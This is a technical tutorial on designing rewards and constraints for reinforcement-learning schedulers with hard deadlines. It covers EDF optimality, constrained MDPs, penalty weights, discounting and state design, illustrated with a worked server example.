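# Reward design for learned policies that must respect hard constraints such as deadlines

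## Learned schedulers, rewards and hard deadlines

Scheduling is the problem of deciding which job a limited resource, such as a processor, a radio channel or a factory machine, should serve next when some jobs must finish by a certain time. Engineers have long scheduled jobs with fixed rules. Some now train schedulers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the decisions that bring more reward. A scheduler trained this way learns to increase its reward, even if that means missing deadlines. For example, if the reward counts finished jobs and one urgent job takes as long as eight others, the scheduler may get the most reward by finishing the other eight and letting the urgent job miss its deadline.

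Liu and Layland's 1973 paper *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* gives an example that is still useful, a computer that points an antenna to track a spacecraft in orbit. Such computers often divide their time between control work and a stream of batch jobs that can wait. The processor runs one job at a time. Each pointing calculation must finish within a fixed time of being requested, and the batch jobs get whatever time is left.

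A schedule assigns each slice of time to one job or to none. Torroni (2013), in *Real-Time Operating Systems M*, calls a schedule feasible if every job finishes within its constraints. Scheduling is preemptive if the scheduler may suspend a running job and resume it later. People who submit batch jobs care about throughput, the number of jobs completed per unit of time. Whoever is responsible for the antenna cares about the miss rate, the share of jobs with deadlines that do not finish in time.

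### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

*Hard Real-Time Computing Systems* (Buttazzo, 2011) classifies deadlines by what happens when a job misses one. A deadline is hard if a late result may have catastrophic consequences for the system under control, as with the signals that drive an actuator. It is firm if a late result is useless but does no damage. For example, a video player does better to skip a frame than to show it very late. A deadline is soft if a late result keeps some of its value, like a message that appears on a screen slightly late.

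Buttazzo advises guaranteeing hard tasks before the system runs, checking firm tasks as they arrive and aborting any that cannot finish in time, and keeping the average response time of soft tasks low. An average is no use for a hard task, which he illustrates with the story of a man who drowned crossing a stream with an average depth of six inches. Erickson and Anderson write in *Soft Real-Time Scheduling* that a hard system is correct only if no task ever misses a deadline, whereas a soft system may miss some, and that researchers have defined "some" in several ways.

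These terms are not used consistently. In *Maximizing Service Reward for Queues with Deadlines*, Raviv and Leshem (2018) call a system soft when an unfinished job incurs a penalty and hard when it merely earns nothing. Their "hard" is close to Buttazzo's "firm". Buttazzo's usage is the one that fits the antenna, but the difference matters for reward design because a reward function that gives credit for finished jobs and no penalty for late ones treats all deadlines as firm, however they are labelled in the requirements document.

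### Earliest deadline first

Under the classical rule for deadlines, earliest deadline first (EDF), the processor always runs the job whose deadline is nearest. If a job with a nearer deadline arrives, the processor interrupts its current job and switches to the new one. EDF requires no estimate of how long any job will take.

Liu and Layland proved how much this simple rule can do. Suppose there are *m* periodic tasks. Task *i* asks for *Cᵢ* units of processor time every *Tᵢ* units, and each request must finish before the next one for the same task arrives. EDF then meets every deadline if and only if

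*C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₘ/Tₘ ≤ 1.*

The left side is the fraction of the processor's time that the tasks need. It obviously cannot exceed 1, but more surprisingly, EDF meets every deadline at any load up to 1. A rule that ranks the tasks once and keeps that ranking guarantees this only up to a load of roughly 70% for large task sets. Take three tasks with periods 3, 4 and 5, where the first two need one unit of processor time per period. Under the best fixed ranking, the third task can have only one unit per period, which leaves more than a fifth of the processor's time idle. Under EDF, it can have about 2.08 units, which uses all of the processor's time.

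The proof assumes periodic requests and constant run-times, which Liu and Layland thought were their least defensible assumptions. In 1974 Michael Dertouzos showed more generally that, for independent jobs arriving at any time on one preemptive processor, EDF meets all deadlines whenever any schedule can.

Baker's *Real Time Systems* presents the reasoning as a swap. If a feasible schedule departs from EDF, at some point it first runs a job B while another waiting job, R, has an earlier deadline. Since the schedule is feasible, R runs later and finishes by its own deadline. The swap moves some of R's work forward into B's place and moves an equal amount of B's work into the time R gave up. R still meets its deadline, and so does B, because its displaced work ends by R's deadline, which comes before B's. Repeating the swap turns the schedule into EDF's without causing a miss.

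The result depends on preemption, because the swap cuts a job into pieces. Without preemption, the only feasible schedule may keep the processor idle until an urgent job arrives, which plain EDF would never do. Baker shows that the result also fails on several processors. It gives no guarantee when no feasible schedule exists, so the designer has to check feasibility separately.

EDF does not account for reward either. Raviv and Leshem consider a server that cannot interrupt a job once started, and each job must start by its deadline. One job takes 30 seconds and must start within 10, while another takes 5 seconds and must start within 20. EDF runs the long job first, so the short one expires while the server is busy. The server could complete both by running the short job first. If each job carries a payment, EDF loses the payment for the short job.

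### Why train a scheduler

Many real problems fall outside EDF's conditions, and for some of them nobody has a fast exact method. *Deadline-Aware TDMA Scheduling for Multihop Networks Using Reinforcement Learning* (Chilukuri, Piao and colleagues, 2021) studies wireless networks in which packets hop from device to device and a central controller decides which devices transmit in each time slot. Finding the best assignment under strict deadlines is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Engineers therefore use rules of thumb, each of which applies the same criterion in every slot. The trained scheduler can change its criterion from slot to slot and account for how each choice affects later slots. In simulation, it reduced the share of late packets by up to 60% compared with the best rule of thumb.

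Two systems from 2026 show the range of current work. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *TempoNet*, trained a scheduler for processors under bursty load. In their own tests, it met 79% of deadlines on an overloaded set of three tasks, far more than EDF did. No scheduler could have met every deadline under that load, but a system that misses a fifth of its deadlines is unfit for hard ones. Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, use a learned scheduler to fit soft neural-network jobs around hard ones on a mix of different chips, but leave the hard deadlines to a separate deterministic check. They hold that learned policies alone cannot be trusted with safety-critical scheduling.

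### States, actions, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning treats scheduling as a series of steps. At each step the scheduler observes a *state*, the information the designer chooses to supply. For Fu and colleagues the central item is each job's slack, the time left to its deadline minus the work it still needs. At time *t*, a job with deadline *d* and remaining work *c* has slack (*d* − *t*) − *c*. A job with zero slack must run without a break to meet its deadline, and a job with negative slack cannot meet it.

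The scheduler then takes an *action*. In TempoNet's single-processor version, it either runs one of the waiting jobs or stays idle. Chilukuri and colleagues' scheduler chooses among six ways of ranking the waiting packets, including EDF. After acting, the scheduler receives a *reward*, which in TempoNet is +1 when a job completes and −1 when a deadline passes with work unfinished. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions, usually by giving the probability π(*a*|*s*) of taking action *a* in state *s*.

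Training does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

*G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value, and at γ = 0.9 only about 35%. A scheduler with a low γ therefore gives little weight to a missed deadline ten steps ahead.

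How does the policy improve? Chilukuri and colleagues use Proximal Policy Optimization, one of a family known as policy gradient methods, which share a basic loop. The policy starts out choosing more or less at random and plays through many episodes. For every action it took, the training program computes the return that followed and compares it with a baseline *b*, typically the average return from that state. It then adjusts the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

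*(G − b) ∇ log π(a|s),*

where ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. An action followed by an above-average return becomes more likely, and one followed by a below-average return becomes less likely. Over thousands of episodes the probabilities drift towards the actions that pay.

TempoNet uses Q-learning instead. It estimates the return each action would lead to and, once trained, picks the action with the highest estimate. Both methods train the scheduler to maximize the return *G*, so a requirement affects what the scheduler learns only if it affects *G* or something outside the reward enforces it.

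### The server example

A small invented example shows the conflict between throughput and deadlines exactly. Time is divided into windows of ten slots, and a single server works on one job per slot. Ten ordinary jobs are always waiting, each of which takes one slot and has no deadline. Every window also brings one hard job, due at the end of slot 10. It needs 4 slots in 90% of windows and 8 slots in the other 10%, and the policy observes which size it is at the start of the window. The server can interrupt the hard job and resume it later.

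Each completed job, ordinary or hard, earns a reward of +1. A hard job that misses its deadline earns nothing. Each window is one episode and γ is 1, so the return is the number of jobs completed.

| Hard job | Share of windows | Return if the server completes it | Return if the server abandons it | Gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4 slots) | 90% | 1 + 6 = 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Large (8 slots) | 10% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 10 | 7 |

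Partly finishing a hard job earns no extra reward, and each slot spent on it is one ordinary job left undone. A policy that will not finish the hard job therefore does best to ignore it from the first slot.

The server has enough time to meet every deadline. At the start of a window, the hard job has 6 slots of slack if it is small and 2 if it is large. Each ordinary job served before it uses one slot of slack, while work on the hard job uses none. Any policy that never lets the slack fall below zero meets the deadline. EDF never misses, because the hard job is the only one with a deadline and EDF serves it first. It finishes the hard job by slot 4 if it is small or slot 8 if it is large, then gives the remaining slots to ordinary jobs, for an average return of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6. A policy that abandons every hard job has a miss rate of 100%, but it is optimal under this reward, with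 a return of 10.

Training quickly leads the policy to abandon large jobs. In a simplified case, the policy chooses once, at the start of each window, whether to serve the hard job or abandon it. An untrained policy that abandons large jobs half the time has an average return of 6.5 in windows with large jobs. Abandoning the job returns 3.5 more than this average and serving it returns 3.5 less, so both kinds of experience push the policy towards abandoning.

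Training always pushes the policy toward abandoning. If the probability of abandoning, *p*, is a logistic function of a single parameter, the slope of the expected return with respect to that parameter is 7*p*(1 − *p*) in large windows and 3*p*(1 − *p*) in small ones. Both slopes are positive for every *p* between 0 and 1, so training would not settle anywhere short of certain abandonment. More episodes or a better learning algorithm would only bring the policy closer to missing every hard deadline.

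## Stating the deadline requirement before writing the reward

The reward in the server example gave one point per finished job and did not account for the hard job being due by slot 10. Before writing any reward, a designer should state the deadline requirement precisely enough that a trained policy can be checked against it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends constraints for this purpose because they separate "what we want" from "what must not happen".

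A designer who needs a policy to meet a deadline can easily reward speed instead. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a policy that reaches its goal as soon as possible from one that reaches it by the deadline. If the goal is one step away and the deadline is in two steps, a policy that waits one step before moving still meets the deadline, though it doesn't arrive as soon as possible. With several jobs, the two aims can conflict. Serving the shortest jobs first minimizes average completion time, but in the server example it fills all ten slots with ordinary jobs, and the job with a hard deadline misses it.

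### Forms of deadline requirement

The strictest requirement is that no job ever misses its deadline. When job sizes or arrivals are random, this means the probability of a miss is zero.

A weaker requirement allows a small probability of missing, but the designer has to say whether that probability applies to each job or to the whole run. Suppose each job may miss with probability 0.001 and a run contains 1,000 jobs. If misses are independent, about 63% of runs contain at least one. For the whole-run version, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one violation is never more than the expected number of violations. Keeping the expected number of misses per run below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any miss below 1%. However, a low chance of any miss does not guarantee a low expected number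 of misses. A policy that misses all 1,000 deadlines in one run out of every hundred has a 1% chance of a miss in a given run, but it averages ten misses per run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a limit on cumulative cost can imply a probability bound without being equivalent to it.

Soft deadlines often come with a limit on the average miss rate. *Dawn of the Dead(line Misses)* (2024) studies the long-run value of that rate. Misses tend to cluster, because a job that overruns leaves a backlog that takes time from the next one. An average miss rate of 20% over 1,000 jobs could mean 200 misses in a row.

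Control engineers often need to rule out such clusters, since a controller may tolerate one late update but not several in a row. They use weakly hard requirements, which limit the misses in every window of consecutive jobs. *SAW* (2020) describes the common form, which allows at most *m* misses among any *K* consecutive jobs. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) also covers limits on consecutive misses and minimum numbers of deadlines met. Designers can combine these, as in an example from *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) that allows two misses in any ten jobs but never two in a row.

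The notation "(2,10)" can allow either two misses or eight, depending on the convention. The older (*m*,*k*)-firm deadline, which *(m,k)-firm constraints and DBP scheduling* (2008) traces to a 1995 paper by Hamdaoui and Ramanathan, requires at least *m* of any *k* consecutive jobs to be on time, whereas *m* in *SAW* counts failures.

The last form limits the worst outcomes, usually measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

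They then tested five standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. Constrained Policy Optimization was the exception, with a mean cost of 19, but it averaged 139 in its worst tenth. Even a policy whose worst tenth averages within the budget can exceed it in some episodes, so a limit above zero on that average is still a soft requirement.

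### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to write such requirements is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999. A Markov decision process is the model of states, actions and rewards used so far. A CMDP adds costs, which it counts separately from the reward and holds below fixed limits. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the problem in essentially this form:

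*maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]*

*subject to: E[ Σₜ βᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ Bᵢ for every i.*

Here π is the policy, *sₜ* and *aₜ* are the state and action at step *t*, and E is the average over the runs the policy might produce, given random arrivals, job sizes and choices. The first line is the expected return, with reward *r* and discount factor γ. In the second line, *cᵢ* is the *i*-th nonnegative cost (not the remaining work, as in the slack formula), and *Bᵢ* is the limit on its expected total. The costs have their own discount factor, β. Kushwaha and colleagues use the same factor for both, but Wachi and colleagues keep them separate, which matters for deadlines. A policy that satisfies every limit is *feasible*.

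The server example needs only one cost, which is 1 if the hard job is unfinished when slot 10 ends and 0 otherwise. With β = 1 and one hard job per window, the expected cost per window is the miss rate, so a limit of *B* = 0.1 allows a miss rate of up to 10%.

Setting *B* = 0 forbids all misses. *FISAR* (2020) uses the same construction to turn a rule about every step into a limit on an undiscounted total. Each violation adds 1, and the total may not exceed zero. The limit also works on the expected total, because a nonnegative total can average zero only if it is zero with probability one.

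Any limit above zero is a limit on an average, and individual runs can far exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example. Each move left earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and moving right ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy moves left five times and then moves right. If only the average may not exceed 5, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but under the second, about 13% of episodes suffer more than 10 units of damage.

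The best policy for a CMDP may also have to choose some actions at random. If the server's miss limit is 5%, the policy with the highest return abandons half of the large jobs, chosen at random. CMDP algorithms commonly search for such policies by adjusting a penalty during training.

The term "constrained Markov decision process" does not specify what is constrained. *Deadline Scheduling as Restless Bandits* (Yu, Xu and Tong, 2016) formulates deadline scheduling this way, but it constrains the number of jobs processed at once. Unfinished jobs incur a penalty in the reward, and the paper calls such deadlines soft.

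### Average limits and neglected jobs

Suppose the server's owner accepts a 10% miss rate and sets *B* = 0.1. Abandoning a large hard job gains 7 completed jobs, while abandoning a small one gains 3. The policy with the highest return therefore uses all its allowed misses on large jobs. Large jobs make up exactly 10% of hard jobs, so the policy misses every large one and finishes every small one. Its average return is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3. Missing 10% of each size instead would return 6.94.

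This policy is an optimal solution to the stated problem, and a dashboard with only the overall miss rate would show it as compliant, even though people who submit large jobs would never get them back on time.

Other requirements that sound similar give different verdicts on this policy:

| Requirement on hard jobs | Does missing every large job satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| No misses | No |
| Average miss rate of at most 10% | Yes |
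| Each job misses with probability at most 10%, judged before its size is known | Yes |
| Each job misses with probability at most 10%, whatever its size | No, large jobs always miss |
| At most 1 miss in any 10 consecutive jobs | No, 26% of ten-job stretches contain two or more large jobs |
| At most 0.1 misses on average in the worst tenth of windows | No, the average there is 1 |

The two probability bounds differ only in which facts about the job they condition on. Before its size is known, every hard job has a 10% chance of being large and therefore missing its deadline, which is within the bound.

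Some requirements that rule out this policy still allow a milder version. For example, if at most one miss is allowed in any ten consecutive jobs, the policy can abandon a large job, finish every job on time for the next nine windows, and then abandon the next large job. If job sizes are independent from window to window, it misses about 53% of large jobs and no small ones.

The designer can fix this by counting misses separately for each class of job that matters and limiting each count. Holding both sizes to a 10% miss rate means allowing at most 0.01 expected misses per window for large jobs, which appear in a tenth of windows, and 0.09 for small ones. The best return under these limits is 6.94. Within a class, the reward still favors missing the jobs that take the most time, so someone who knows which jobs would cause harm if neglected has to define the classes.

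### Discounted limits and late misses

Many algorithms discount costs as they discount rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a missed deadline at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of a miss at the start. A policy can therefore satisfy a limit on discounted costs by postponing its misses.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a common way to convert a permitted violation rate to a discounted limit, which is to divide the rate by 1 − β. A rate of 10% with β = 0.99 gives a limit of 0.1/0.01 = 10. The conversion assumes that violations are spread evenly over the episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps with one deadline at each step, a policy that meets the first 230 deadlines and misses the other 770 has a discounted cost of about 9.9, so it satisfies a limit intended to allow 10% of deadlines to be missed even though it misses 77%.

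*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the fact that a discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum over a run that continues after each step with probability β, the discount factor. At β = 0.99 the average run lasts 100 steps, so a limit discounted at that rate suits a server that restarts about every 100 steps but is a poor fit for one that runs for months.

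If episodes have a fixed length, the designer can set β = 1 and count every miss equally. For a server that runs indefinitely, the total may grow without bound, so the natural measure is the long-run average cost per step. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) argue for this criterion in *ACPO* because discounted costs lead training towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. They also report that algorithms built for discounted problems perform poorly on average-cost ones even with a discount factor close to 1, so the change may require a different algorithm. However, a burst of a thousand misses in the first hour has no effect on the long-run average if the server then runs forever without another.

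With a limit of zero, discounting makes no difference in theory, since even a heavily discounted miss pushes the total above zero. It still matters in training because the algorithm estimates this total from samples, and noise can easily hide a miss that adds only 0.007. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the implementations they tested train on discounted estimates, while their evaluation counts undiscounted totals. A designer who reads only the training curves may therefore not see the quantity that the requirement limits.

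### Feasibility and overload

Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraints. When the constraints are deadlines, the designer can often check this assumption before training. For periodic tasks on one processor, Liu and Layland's load test is enough. If the load exceeds 1, the system is *overloaded* and no scheduler can meet every deadline.

Suppose every window brings two jobs with hard deadlines, one of 8 slots and one of 4, both due at slot 10. Together they need 12 slots, but only 10 are available (a load of 1.2), so at least one job misses its deadline in every window. Changing the reward can change which job misses, but it cannot prevent a miss. A larger penalty lowers every policy's score, and even the best policy still misses. If training raises the penalty until the misses stop, the penalty will keep rising indefinitely.

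If the requirement is that no job ever misses, the test needs worst-case run-times. Suppose instead that each 10-slot window brings two hard jobs, each independently small (4 slots) with probability 90% and large (8 slots) with probability 10%. They need 8.8 slots on average, a load of 0.88. But in 19% of windows at least one job is large, so the two need at least 12 slots and one must miss. Even the best possible scheduler therefore misses 9.5% of these hard jobs. A 10% limit on the average miss rate is barely feasible, and limits of 5% or zero are infeasible.

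When jobs are due before the end of their period, the load test can also pass an infeasible workload. Two jobs of 3 slots each, both due at slot 5 of a ten-slot window, have a load of 0.6 but need 6 slots in the first 5. For independent, preemptible jobs that arrive irregularly at one processor, the designer can check feasibility by replaying a recorded workload under EDF. Because EDF is optimal for such jobs, a missed deadline in the replay means that no policy could have met every deadline in that recording. If the replay meets every deadline, the recorded workload was feasible, but later workloads may not be.

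Overload is normal in many applications. Yu and colleagues give the example of an electric-vehicle charging station, where cars arrive at random with their own energy needs and departure times, and there are typically too few servers to meet all the demand. The designer can then either accept that the deadlines are soft and choose a limit the workload allows, or use *admission control*, a rule that refuses or diverts some jobs on arrival so that the accepted ones can all finish on time.

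Admission control has to come first whenever the accepted deadlines are hard and worst-case demand can exceed capacity. The deadline requirement must then also limit refusals, because a scheduler that accepts no jobs misses no deadlines.

A feasible requirement can still be hard to meet through training. On one of their navigation tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint, some aimed directly at the worst episodes. As they tightened the constraints, return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, more than five times the budget. On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought this cost within budget and kept a high return. They suggest the results differed because safe episodes with high returns were common in the running tasks and rare in the navigation ones, though they did not isolate the cause. For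 a scheduler, the replay under EDF shows whether a policy without misses exists, so a designer whose training fails can tell whether the problem is the requirement or the training.

### Time and remaining work in the state

A policy can meet a deadline reliably only if its observations distinguish the situations that call for different actions. Reinforcement learning normally assumes the *Markov property*, meaning that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that leaving the remaining time out of the observations breaks this assumption, because two situations that differ only in the time left look the same to the policy. This problem is known as state aliasing.

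Their simplest example has two states. In state A, the policy can wait, which earns nothing, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where every further step gives a reward of -1. Since the episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. A policy can learn this if it observes the time left. If it observes only that it is in A, it cannot tell the last step from the first, and the best it can do is never jump.

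In another example, a policy moves around a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and the episode ends after three steps. A policy trained without the time left as an input always moves towards the nearest goal, even when it cannot arrive in time. With that input, the trained policy stays where it is when both goals are out of reach. A scheduler has the same problem when it gives slots to a job that can no longer finish in time.

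Suppose the policy in the server example observes the hard job's remaining work but not the clock. At the start of a window with a small job, it observes 4 slots of work left and ordinary jobs waiting. If it chooses an ordinary job, it observes the same thing in the next slot, so unless it chooses at random, it will keep serving ordinary jobs until the deadline has passed. It can reliably meet the deadline only by serving the hard job first, as EDF does. That does no harm in this example, but it wastes the slack wherever ordinary jobs benefit from a quick response.

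A policy that observes the time left but not the remaining work lacks the information to determine whether to wait, start or give up. Suppose 6 slots are left before a hard deadline and the job has not started. A job that needs 4 slots can wait for up to 2, but one that needs more than 6 can no longer finish in time.

Yu and colleagues therefore describe each waiting job by two numbers, the time to its deadline and its remaining work. The time falls by 1 in every slot, and the remaining work falls by 1 only in slots when a processor works on the job. The slack, which they call laxity, is the time minus the remaining work. Supplying both numbers is worthwhile because slack alone loses information. A job with 3 slots left and 1 slot of work has the same slack as one with 9 slots left and 7 slots of work, but it will free the processor much sooner.

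Pardo and colleagues ran the same training algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the time left as an input. The version with the time left generally learned better and more stably. The gap was widest with a discount factor of 1, which a designer needs in order to count early and late misses equally. At that setting, the version without the time left often failed completely.

Some requirements also depend on past misses. If at most one job in any ten consecutive jobs may miss its deadline, whether the scheduler can allow a miss now depends on the last nine outcomes, so the state should include them. Similarly, if the total cost of every run is capped, the state should include the cost so far. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, note that a policy that ignores the cost already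 incurred may not be feasible under such a cap, and they add the running total to the state. Liu and colleagues also put time into the state, in a form designed to keep the number of states manageable.

Training episodes have to end, even if the real server never stops. If an episode ends at step 1,000 and a hard job is due at step 1,005, the return never includes the penalty for missing it, and the policy learns that it can neglect such jobs. Pardo and colleagues saw a similar problem with a simulated hopping robot, which learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out because the fall came after the end of the episode. When the cut-off exists only for training, they recommend adding the estimated value of the final state to the return, as though the run had continued. Trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

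## Paying for throughput and charging for misses

The commonest way to put a deadline into a reward is to subtract a fixed amount, the *penalty weight* *w*, for each miss:

*reward = jobs completed − w × hard deadlines missed.*

Suppose the reward is throughput minus a weight *w* for each missed deadline. A policy trained on this reward learns to miss a deadline whenever the time freed lets it gain more than *w* elsewhere. To choose *w*, the designer has to work out how much reward the policy can gain from a miss.

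### The break-even weight

In the server example, abandoning the hard job now returns 10 − *w* instead of 10. Finishing a small hard job returns 7, which is better than abandoning it if the weight *w* is above 3. Finishing a large one returns only 3, so *w* must be above 7.

| Penalty weight | Small hard jobs | Large hard jobs | Miss rate | Jobs completed per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Abandoned | Abandoned | 100% | 10 |
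| Between 3 and 7 | Finished | Abandoned | 10% | 7.3 |
| Above 7 | Finished | Finished | 0% | 6.6 |

Suppose the designer picks a weight of 5. During training the miss rate falls from near 100% and levels off at 10%. The policy is then already optimal for this reward. Its average return is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 6.8, while EDF, which never misses, returns 6.6. The plateau looks like imperfect learning, but training for longer or using a bigger network would not lower the miss rate.

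The same comparison works as a test on real workloads. The designer takes a workload that EDF can schedule without a miss and scores both EDF and the trained policy with the training reward. If the trained policy misses deadlines and still scores higher, the weight is too low. If it misses deadlines and scores lower, training has not found the policy that maximizes the reward, whether or not the weight is high enough.

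Suppose a policy averages *M* misses and earns Δ*R* more reward, before penalties, than the best policy that never misses. It scores at least as well overall unless the penalty per miss, *w*, exceeds Δ*R*/*M*. To make every policy that misses score worse, *w* must exceed the largest such ratio. If the problem has finitely many states and actions and some policy never misses, a large enough finite *w* exists.

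That weight depends on the workload. In the server example, a hard job of *n* slots has a break-even weight of *n* − 1. If a designer tests with jobs of up to 8 slots and sets the weight to 7.5, the resulting policy will abandon 9-slot jobs if it generalizes correctly. The break-even weight also depends on the value of other work. If each ordinary job earned 2 points instead of 1, the two thresholds would rise from 3 and 7 to 7 and 15.

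A fixed weight is also a poor way to reach a chosen miss rate. In the table, the rate jumps from 100% to 10% to zero, and no weight reliably produces 5%. At a weight of exactly 7, finishing a large job and abandoning it earn the same reward, so every miss rate from 0 to 10% is optimal and the result depends on chance variation in training. Some methods avoid guessing the weight by adjusting it during training.

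A policy may take a long time to learn to finish large jobs if the weight is just above the threshold. At a weight of 7.5, finishing a large job returns only 0.5 more than abandoning it. For the simple logistic policy described earlier, the slope towards finishing large jobs is then one fourteenth as steep as the slope towards abandoning them was without a penalty. Large jobs also appear in only a tenth of windows, which may slow learning further.

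### Penalties that arrive late

These thresholds assume a discount factor of γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, they rise to about 3.7 and 10.9, because the penalty comes at the end of slot 10, after the policy has collected the rewards it gains by neglecting the hard job.

The best policy that finishes a small job under discounting serves six ordinary jobs first and leaves the hard job for slots 7 to 10. Abandoning the hard job instead adds ordinary jobs in slots 7, 8 and 9. (Slot 10 earns one point either way.) A reward that arrives *j* slots before the penalty counts for 1/γ*ʲ* times as much, so the break-even weight is

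*1/0.9 + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9³ ≈ 3.7.*

The sum for a large job has seven terms and is about 10.9. A weight of 8 protects every hard job at γ = 1 but not the large ones at γ = 0.9.

Because discounting makes early points count for more, the best policy serves ordinary jobs until the hard job has no slack left, and any overrun then causes a miss. A policy that has to serve the hard job first, for example because it can't observe the clock, gives up ordinary jobs when they are worth most. Its thresholds are about 7.0 and 13.5.

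The effect of discounting grows quickly with delay. If a policy gains reward now and is penalized *n* steps later, the penalty's weight must be 1/γⁿ times larger than without discounting. For a penalty 100 steps away, that factor is 2.7 with γ = 0.99 and nearly 38,000 with γ = 0.9.

Yu and colleagues derived a formula that shows this in their model of electric-vehicle charging. They rank jobs by the Whittle index, a score that measures how much the scheduler gains by serving a job in the current slot. When the cost of processing is constant, a job with slack scores only its profit per slot, regardless of its deadline. Once the slack is gone, the score also includes the extra penalty that skipping this slot would cause, multiplied by β^(*T*−1), where β is the discount factor and *T* is the number of slots to the deadline. With β = 0.9 and a penalty of 10 per unfinished unit of work, this adds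 10 for a job due at the end of the current slot and about 3.1 for one due in 12 slots, although both jobs need every slot they have left.

If the policy's inputs include the remaining work, the designer can apply the penalty earlier, as soon as the slack falls below zero and a miss is certain. In the server example, that happens when the server takes its seventh ordinary job in a window with a small hard job, or its third in a window with a large one. Applying the penalty then lowers the thresholds for γ = 0.9 to about 2.7 and 5.2. This doesn't work when run-times are uncertain, because nobody can tell when the miss became unavoidable.

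### Rare misses and very large weights

Suppose a fault makes the hard job miss its deadline in one window out of 10,000, and the server can prevent this by using three slots for a check at the start of every window. The check displaces 3 ordinary jobs per window and prevents 0.0001 misses on average. By the same ratio as before, the weight must exceed 3/0.0001 = 30,000. For a fault that occurs once in a million windows, it must exceed 3 million.

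A weight this large correctly reflects how much a miss matters, but it makes training difficult. Take *w* = 60,000, at which the check saves an expected 6 points per window and lowers throughput by 3 jobs, worth 3 points. If the policy skips the check, about 90% of batches of 1,000 windows contain no miss, and in those batches skipping looks better by 3 jobs per window. The remaining batches contain at least one window with a return near −60,000, which affects a policy gradient update about 20,000 times as much as a difference of 3 jobs. The returns have a standard deviation of about 600, so estimating their average with a standard error of one job takes about 360,000 windows.

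Common ways of stabilizing training can distort the balance between throughput and misses. Many programs divide returns by their standard deviation within a batch. In a batch of 1,000 windows with one miss, the standard deviation is about 1,900, which shrinks a difference of 3 jobs to 0.0016, so the policy learns almost nothing about throughput from that batch. Other programs clip extreme rewards. Clipping at −10 reduces a weight of 60,000 to 10, so skipping the check again gives the policy a higher expected reward.

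Methods that estimate values have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues train TempoNet's network by minimizing the squared difference between its estimate for an action and a target built from the reward and later estimates. If some targets are near −60,000, a 1% error on them is 600 points, while choosing well between two ordinary jobs may depend on a difference of one point. The network will tend to fit the large values first.

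### Idling and refused jobs

A heavy penalty can make a policy too cautious when the policy can avoid penalties by doing less. The server example does not have this problem, because the hard job arrives whatever the policy does and the server always has time to finish it. The optimal policy is therefore the same with a penalty weight of 8 or 8,000.

For example, suppose the policy can refuse jobs without penalty. Accepting a job that has probability *p* of missing its deadline earns an average reward of (1 − *p*) − *wp*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *w*). With a weight of 99, the best policy refuses every job with more than a 1% chance of being late. With a weight of 30,000, it refuses nearly every job on a busy server.

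Training can produce a policy that refuses every job even if a much better policy exists. Suppose a job finished on time earns one point and a late one loses 99. An untrained policy that accepts every job and finishes half of them late then averages −49 points per job. Refusing everything earns zero, so training quickly moves towards refusal. Once the policy refuses every job, it no longer gets the experience it needs to learn to finish them on time.

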